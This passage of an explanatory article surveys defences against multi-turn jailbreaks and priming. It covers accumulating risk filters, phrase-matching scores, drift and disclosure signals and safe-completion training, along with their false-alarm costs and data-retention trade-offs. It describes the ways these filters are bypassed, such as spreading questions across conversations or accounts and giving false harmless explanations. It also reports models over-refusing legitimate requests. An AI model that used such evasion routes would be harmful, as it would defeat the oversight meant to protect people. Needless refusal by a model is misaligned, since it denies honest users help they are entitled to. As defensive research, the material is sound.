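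The last column shows a way around this. The filter subtracts a baseline, slightly above what ordinary chat scores, before it adds each turn, and it never lets the total fall below zero. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and it dates from the 1950s. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, applied it to jailbreaks with the formula

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from *G*₀ = 0.

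Λₜ is the natural logarithm of the odds that turn *t* is harmful, and κ is the average of Λₜ in harmless conversations. A small network estimates those odds from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If *G* comes close to the alarm threshold without reaching it, the system simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages typical of attackers and eight times with harmless ones. It raises the alarm early if the two sets of simulations differ enough.

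On the main test set, the system caught 89% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. On average, its alarm came 1.1 turns before the model's first harmful reply. Without CUSUM, which waits for evidence to build up, the system caught 94% of attacks and caught them sooner, but it flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations to match the attacks in topic and approximate length, but differences in writing style may still have made the test easier.

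Subtracting a baseline also lets harmless turns cancel out risky ones. In the book club, each turn of chat takes 0.05 off the total and each pointed question adds 0.15, so three turns of chat cancel out the increase from one question.

A filter can avoid this arithmetic by rescoring the accumulated text after every turn. When Qiu and Li compared single user messages with accumulated ones, accumulation raised accuracy from 77% to 89% and cut the share of harmless conversations that the detector flagged from 51% to 22%. That is a large improvement, but a service that interrupted about a fifth of harmless conversations would still be unusable.

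### Peak + Accumulation

Many companies put a filter in a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and inspects each request. A proxy filter often has to decide almost instantly, without calling a language model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a scoring formula for this setting. The filter compares each user message with lists of suspicious phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to change the model's role and 0.3 for claims of special permission. A turn's score is the sum of the weights it triggers, up to 1. The conversation's score, also capped at 1, is

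score = peak + 0.45 × *m* + 0.15 × (*c* − 1) + bonuses.

The peak is the highest turn score, *m* is the share of turns that match any category, and *c* is the number of different categories matched (the third term is zero if there are none). The formula adds a bonus of 0.2 if the scores have risen over at least three turns in a row. To counter repeated tries, it adds 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The filter blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7.

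If four turns all match one category with weight 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the conversation. A weighted average would give 0.5, however long the attack went on. If only the last of four turns matches, with weight 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the conversation continues.

The formula uses the share of matching turns, not their number, so it doesn't penalise long honest chats. But for the same reason, the book club conversation scores 0.75 whether it has two pointed questions or ten, since every turn matches in both cases.

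In a test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). The test was favourable because Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from jailbreak sentences in the same categories that the filter looks for. The result also depends heavily on the weights. Raising the weight on *m* from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77% to 90%, because a conversation full of matches scoring 0.3 then just reaches the threshold.

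The formula caught nothing in two other collections, where the attacks used innocuous wording. Corll left these collections out of the main results because phrase matching can't detect such attacks. Phrase matching would mostly miss priming for the same reason, and no formula for combining scores will help if every turn scores zero.

The turn scores therefore have to be based on more than matching phrases. In *THRD*, a language model rates each turn from 1 to 5, and these ratings contribute to a score for the conversation. In one version of the instructions, the model must consider both a harmless and a harmful reading of the turn, and choose the lower rating unless it finds concrete evidence of harm.

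### Drift, disclosure and compliance

Mishra and colleagues score how a conversation changes, using three signals. The first is drift from the opening topic:

*S*₁ = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ).

Here *e*₀ and *e*ₜ are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a text. The text for *e*₀ is what the user first said they wanted, and the text for *e*ₜ is a summary of the conversation at turn *t*. If the subject hasn't changed, *S*₁ is 0.

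The second signal, *S*₂, tracks how much sensitive information the model has revealed. Software picks out people, organisations and places in the replies and records which facts about each have come up. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The software multiplies the total weight for each person or organisation by the square of the share of their profile that is complete. For one person whose facts all have the same weight, half a profile scores 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 and a full profile scores 1. Squaring reflects the idea that scattered facts are fairly safe but a complete set can identify or expose someone.

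The third signal, *S*₃, measures whether the model is becoming more willing to comply. The detector fits a straight line to the model's refusals over a window of recent turns and reverses the sign of the slope, so *S*₃ rises as refusals become rarer. After rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1, the simple version of the detector combines them as

risk = 0.35 × *S*₁ + 0.45 × *S*₂ + 0.20 × *S*₃.

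To test the detectors, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations from templates. Half were harmful, and each harmful conversation had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. The weighted sum had an AUROC of only 0.598. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

The results varied widely between kinds of attack. The sum worked almost perfectly when the user wore down the model's refusals or split a request into fragments. It failed when the user collected facts about a person, with an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless conversations of this kind were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and they contained more names that the software recognised than the harmful ones, which were about fictional people. *S*₂ therefore rated the harmless conversations as riskier.

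The learned version, CRA-Net, is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters. It keeps a set of numbers as its memory and updates them at every turn from the three signals and five other measurements, including reply length and an ordinary per-turn filter's score. It can learn that a little drift matters more when disclosures are also rising, which a fixed sum can't express. Training penalised the network if its memory revealed how many turns had passed.

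CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the template conversations. This fell to 0.829 when the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates, then retrained and retested the network, so much of the first result probably came from recognising stock phrases. They later expanded the benchmark to five kinds of attack, trained the network on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC on the untrained kind averaged 0.63, and was below 0.5 for two of the five.

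Given these results, CRA-Net performs surprisingly well on attacks written by people. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 such attacks from the CoSafe dataset with 222 ordinary chats. In CoSafe, later messages refer back to earlier ones, as in the book club's "Was it the person we talked about first?" All the conversations had three turns, and CRA-Net had trained only on synthetic ones. The two guard models in the comparison received the full conversation.

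| Detector | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.997 |

The weighted sum scored nearly every honest chat as riskier than nearly every attack, probably because it treats topic drift as a sign of risk and honest users change the subject more than attackers do. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model from Alibaba, did best with no memory beyond the text, which suggests that a good guard model with the full history may not need separate signals.

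Operators also have to choose a threshold for any of these detectors. With the threshold that researchers had set on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16% of the chats. The attacks and the chats also came from different collections, so a detector could score well partly by telling the collections apart.

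The paper reports an AUROC above 0.95 for Qwen3Guard, but also says that catching 90% of attacks would mean flagging every ordinary chat. One of these figures must be wrong, because a detector with that many false alarms couldn't have such a high AUROC.

The main argument for CRA-Net is that it is small and scores each turn as it arrives. The network runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but computing its three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, close to the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard needed to read the whole transcript. At 128 turns, computing the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the software reprocessed the growing history each time.

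### When counting turns is enough

On the full CoSafe collection, the same weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999. The collection contains 750 gradual attacks with three turns each and 1,050 comparison conversations with one turn each, so a detector that only counts turns scores 1.0. Many of the comparison conversations are themselves direct attacks.

Mishra and colleagues report this problem and treat the CoSafe result only as a diagnostic. When they replaced the comparison group with ordinary three-turn chats, the weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083. They also tested the CoSafe threshold on 120 ordinary conversations of varying length, and it flagged every one.

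Removing the turn count from a detector's inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the working paper *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 automated, gradually escalating attacks against four models, then tried to predict which would succeed. They represented each message as a point in space, so that a conversation traced a path, and measured properties such as the path's length and directness. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991.

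Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always used all eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the measurements, the AUROC stayed at 0.991, because longer conversations also trace longer paths.

They then took the 2,926 conversations that had lasted at least six turns and used only the first six turns of each. The AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns it was still 0.61, so there seems to be a weak early signal. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 with six turns and 0.49, no better than chance, with four. That comparison is a little unfair because Llama Guard labels harmful content and isn't designed to predict whether an attack will work.

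All the conversations were attacks, so the classifiers learned to separate successful attackers from unsuccessful ones. A filter needs to separate attackers from honest users, and the study doesn't show that the same signal would do that. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes a related problem in other research, where some datasets count any attempt as a jailbreak and others count only successes.

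The early signal may also partly reflect which model was replying. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against the most resistant of the four models and 81% against the least resistant, and the classifiers' measurements included the path of the replies. Testing each model separately would show how much this matters.

### After the alarm

A score built up from weak evidence will sometimes be wrong, so blocking the user immediately may be too harsh. Mishra and colleagues recommend that the service first warn the user and ask what they are trying to do. If the risk remains, the service can ask for extra confirmation, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only as a last resort.

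The filter can also warn the model. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents STREAM, a moderator that reads the conversation and, if it detects a harmful aim, adds a warning to the user's latest message. The model can then answer or refuse. To train the moderator, people labelled every turn of 2,177 multi-turn attacks for harmful intent and severity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote explanations of the labels. The moderator has only 1.5 billion parameters.

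Kuo and colleagues tested it with three automated multi-turn attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the target, the average attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 40.7%, which the paper's summary gives as a relative reduction of 51.2%. The success rates of two attacks fell from 88% to 18% and from 62% to 14%, but the third still worked 90% of the time. On two other models, the average rate stayed close to 58%.

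Most of the reduction came from the training. Without it, the same small model lowered the average rate only to 79.3%, and the best existing guard model in the same role lowered it to 66%. GPT-4.1's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with the moderator, perhaps because some ordinary questions triggered warnings. The researchers didn't measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests.

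A simpler option is to remind the model before every reply, without waiting for an alarm, to review the whole conversation and consider what the user is trying to achieve overall. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested this reminder on Llama-3.1-8B against seven automated multi-turn attacks. It also measured how often the model fully answered harmless prompts that sound sensitive. The table compares the reminder with two other defences: Llama Guard 3 checking each reply in the context of the whole conversation, and the researchers' own trained model.

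| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Whole-history reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 with history | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The reminder blocked many attacks, but it also made the model much more likely to treat any user as suspicious, even though the reminder included an instruction not to refuse just because a topic was sensitive.

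TRACE trains the model to write a hidden assessment before each reply. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as false authority or gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and for a hostile one, scores each out of ten, and rates the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. The model answers normally at 1 or 2, gives only general information at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. Weighing both readings probably helps explain why the trained model refuses so few harmless prompts, though its training also included conversations on sensitive subjects that it was supposed to answer.

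TRACE detects manipulation more often as an attack goes on, even though it keeps no running total. It found a sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns during attacks, while the share stayed near zero throughout harmless conversations. Two of the seven attack methods were absent from its training, and they succeeded 20% and 19% of the time, so the defence seems to work reasonably well against unfamiliar attacks. Applying the same training to a Qwen model lowered the average success rate of attacks on it from 77.0% to 13.8%.

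The hidden assessment adds about 250 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 520 during attacks. The sensitive-sounding prompts in the table were all single messages, so they don't show how often TRACE would wrongly refuse someone late in a long, honest conversation. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the list of signs could try to avoid them.

### A new conversation starts from zero

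All of these defences track risk only within one conversation. Yan and colleagues reset their total to zero for each new conversation, and Mishra and colleagues' detector starts each one with an empty record of disclosures and refusals. Suppose the book club's filter subtracts 0.15 per turn, so that each pointed question adds a net 0.15, and raises an alarm at 1.0. Ten pointed questions in one conversation trigger the alarm at the seventh. If the user instead asks five today and five tomorrow in a new conversation, the total reaches only 0.75 each time and the filter never raises an alarm.

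Resetting the score when a new conversation starts matters less for priming than for splitting a task or repeating a request, because the new conversation normally clears the priming content too. But some services let the model remember earlier chats, so old messages might still influence it after the filter's score has returned to zero. OpenAI's safety summaries carry over between conversations, but they don't contribute to a running score. An operator could attach the score to the user's account instead, though a person could still divide the questions among several accounts.

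## What do these defences cost honest users?

Priming messages look harmless because most messages like them are harmless. Nearly everyone who chats about detective fiction before asking about a particular murderer just likes detective fiction. Honest conversations of this kind far outnumber hostile ones, so a filter that screens for priming can raise more false alarms than true ones even with a low false positive rate.

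Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are hostile. If its filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it raises 90 true alarms and about 500 false ones. Roughly 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

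share of alarms that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

| Hostile conversations per million | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 90 | 3,800 | 2% |
| 100 | 16% | 90 | 160,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |

These false positive rates are illustrative, but the two lowest match refusal rates that Anthropic reported for its classifiers, and 16% is roughly the rate CRA-Net would have needed to catch 90% of human-written attacks. The numbers of hostile conversations are invented, and changing them changes the results. When attackers are ten times as common, the same filter's flags go from mostly wrong to mostly right.

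Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If the 0.05% applied to each exchange separately and the mistakes were independent, a forty-turn conversation would have about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰).

### Explaining a harmless purpose

An honest user who gets a refusal can explain what they want. *Useless but Safe?* introduced CarryOnBench in April 2026 to measure how well this works. The benchmark starts from 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose behind them. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and the purpose turns out to be a marketing course. The researchers tested 14 models under four conditions:

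- the request alone
- the request with its harmless purpose stated at once
- a conversation in which the user explains the purpose in at least one later message
- a conversation in which the user only objects, rewords the request or says things like "I see"

The conversations were 4 to 12 messages long, and a language model wrote the user's messages from a fixed plan. For each request, the researchers listed harmless information that would serve the purpose, 18 items on average, and counted how many the tested model supplied. A separate model scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as harmful.

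Models supplied 11% to 38% of the checklist in reply to the request alone, and 25% to 72% when the purpose came with it. After explanations later in the conversation, they supplied 37% to 75%. Four of the models show how much the cost in safety varied:

| Model | Checklist, request alone | Checklist, purpose stated at once | Checklist, purpose explained later | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, purpose explained later |
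|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more of the listed items when the user explained the purpose later rather than at the start. The researchers take this as a sign that accumulated context works better than stating the purpose immediately. But the scoring counts every item that appears in any reply, so the longer conversations had more chances to cover the list.

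The harm figures have the same problem, because a conversation counts as harmful if any one reply is harmful. The conversations without explanations covered the same range of lengths, so they provide a useful comparison. Averaged over the 14 models, the worst harm score in a conversation rose by about 1.5 points with explanations and 0.65 without. Explanations therefore seem to make the models less safe, but a good part of the rise would have happened without them.

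What the user wrote also mattered. Explaining the purpose without repeating the request raised checklist coverage by 16 percentage points over the model's average, and the harm score by 0.32. Repeating the request with the purpose attached helped about as much (15 points) but raised the harm score by 0.84. When users objected or merely reworded the request, as annoyed honest users are quite likely to do, models supplied less than average, with no gain in safety.

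A refusal may also lead to more refusals. *Useless but Safe?* tested conversations of only a few exchanges, but *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested for exaggerated caution in 30 scenarios of 20 turns each. At each turn, the model received the new request and up to four of its own latest replies. The researchers report that unexpected replies can accumulate in this context and raise the refusal rate, although three of the models showed little or no increase. If a model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, an unnecessary refusal could make it more likely to refuse an honest user's later requests, much as a run of helpful answers can make it more likely to comply with a harmful request.

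### When the explanation is false

All the users in CarryOnBench have harmless purposes, because the researchers took them from descriptions that people had checked. A real service has only the user's word. Someone with a harmful aim can prime the model with the same explanation that an honest user, such as the marketing student, gives to clear up a misunderstanding. The model gives both users the same range of replies because it has the same text in its context.

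How much an explanation should count depends on who tends to give it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | honest) / P(explanation | dishonest).

Suppose a member of the book club says, "I've finished the novel and I'm writing a review." If 40% of honest members and 10% of cheats would say this, the odds that the member is honest quadruple. Once cheats learn that the line works and 40% of them use it too, the club can't use it to tell them from honest members. An explanation that is easy to invent tends to lose its value as evidence as soon as models become more likely to answer people who give it.

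Models might refuse more often when users give such explanations, which would hurt users who are telling the truth. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, refused or gave only vague help 12% of the time. The rate was 21.8% when students said they were authorised and 11.6% otherwise. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often in riskier requests, but removing the claim from those same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who fake them.

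The logs that Talos analysed show the opposite mistake, in which models helped attackers who falsely claimed to have permission. Models can evidently reject true claims as well as accept false ones, and simply telling them to trust users more or less would reduce one error while increasing the other.

### What to do with a flagged conversation

Because most alarms may be false, a developer's choice of response matters almost as much as the filter's accuracy. Refusing is easy and immediate, but in the opening example it would turn away about 500 honest users to stop 90 attackers. It also may not prevent harm for long. In CarryOnBench, conversations that began with a flat refusal became about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer, once the user had explained a purpose. Those refusals came from the model itself, and a filter that ended the conversation would not have this weakness.

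People also dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants act out harmless or malicious motives and rate a chatbot's replies. Compared with a flat refusal, a general answer without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half. The participant's motive made almost no difference. The general answers included no notice that anything was missing, so some of their appeal may come from users not noticing the refusal.

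#### A more limited answer

OpenAI trains its models to limit what they reveal instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward as

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is, while a safe reply earns more if it helps, including by suggesting an alternative.

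In a controlled comparison of two otherwise similar models, human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe from the model with the new training and 87% from the model trained on refusals. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30%. GPT-5, which had the new training, also made mistakes that were less serious than those of its predecessor, o3. Graders rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biological risks moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

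This approach seems well suited to defending against priming because it depends less on guessing the user's intent. If the limit applies to what the model writes, a friendly history shouldn't help someone get dangerous details. But the model still reads that history before applying the limit, so the history may influence its decision. Yuan and colleagues break down their results by apparent intent, not by what came earlier in a conversation.

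Leaving out the details is also not enough to make an answer safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. For the ambiguous versions, an automated judge rated 52% of direct answers and 58% of high-level answers unsafe. The rate was 19% when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely.

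In the book club example, "Someone who worked outdoors and resented the will" is a high-level answer that still gives away the gardener, while an explanation of how detective writers hide clues in plain sight does not. Models may also have tended to give high-level answers to the riskiest requests, which would make such answers look worse than they are.

#### A clarifying question

When a model asks what the user wants, an honest person has to send one more message. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity in ordinary questions but rarely ask about it. Developers can encourage models to ask. In tests of 13 models, instructions to ask for clarification raised the share of replies that did so from 32% to 47% (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*).

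Those instructions didn't make the models better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this ability with

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe ones that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones has a *d*′ of about 2.1. So does a model that refuses 96% and 37%, because it is stricter with everyone. Most instructions shifted models along this trade-off. The average *d*′ was 2.28 with instructions to clarify and 2.46 with instructions to answer directly.

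The comparison is somewhat unfair to clarifying questions, because it counts each question as a failure to refuse and never supplies an answer. A question's value depends on how the model uses the answer. If the model fulfils the original request after any plausible answer, the question protects nobody. It is better for the model to limit its help to what the stated purpose requires. The marketing student needs to know how brands imitate a celebrity's tone, but doesn't need a convincing fake account. Someone who lies about being a marketing student would then get only the marketing lesson.

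#### A second check or a human reviewer

A stricter second check can remove many false alarms before users notice them. If it confirmed 95% of the 90 true alarms and cleared 90% of the 500 false ones, about 86 attackers and 50 honest users would remain flagged. Anthropic's two-stage cascade already works this way, and the 0.05% is the rate after its second stage. A further check would help only if it made different mistakes or used new information. The service could also warn the model and let it decide how to respond, as STREAM does.

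Human reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but they are slow. At an assumed five minutes per conversation, the 590 alarms in the opening example would take 49 hours to review, and the 3,890 alarms at the higher false positive rate would take 324. By then, the user would have received a reply or given up. Review is therefore better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to suspend an account or reverse a suspension. It also lets a stranger read users' conversations, and about 85% of the 590 flagged conversations would belong to honest people.

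### Who gets to keep the conversation

A filter can catch priming within one conversation without storing anything, because it can read the earlier turns when the model does and then discard them. It needs to store data when the evidence is spread over several conversations, as with repeated attempts or a task split across sessions.

Since June 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for many business customers that had arranged for it to keep nothing. It argues that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, show up only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that they can't alter records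 each access.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that requiring data logs would be "unpopular with customers" and might hurt its business. If its systems wrongly flag a consumer's chat as a policy violation, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

OpenAI also keeps logs from its programming interface for up to 30 days by default, but lets approved customers opt out. The safety checks for those customers had judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents a system that looks for patterns across interactions while the content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected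 problem. A customer who thinks an alarm is false can choose to share the conversation and appeal. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the opt-out for particular customers and models, after notifying the customers, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* has since announced a similar scheme, starting in phases in autumn 2026, that lets businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alarms go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to find staff to review them. This keeps the conversations away from Anthropic, but an employer may now read an employee's harmless chat if it triggers an alarm.
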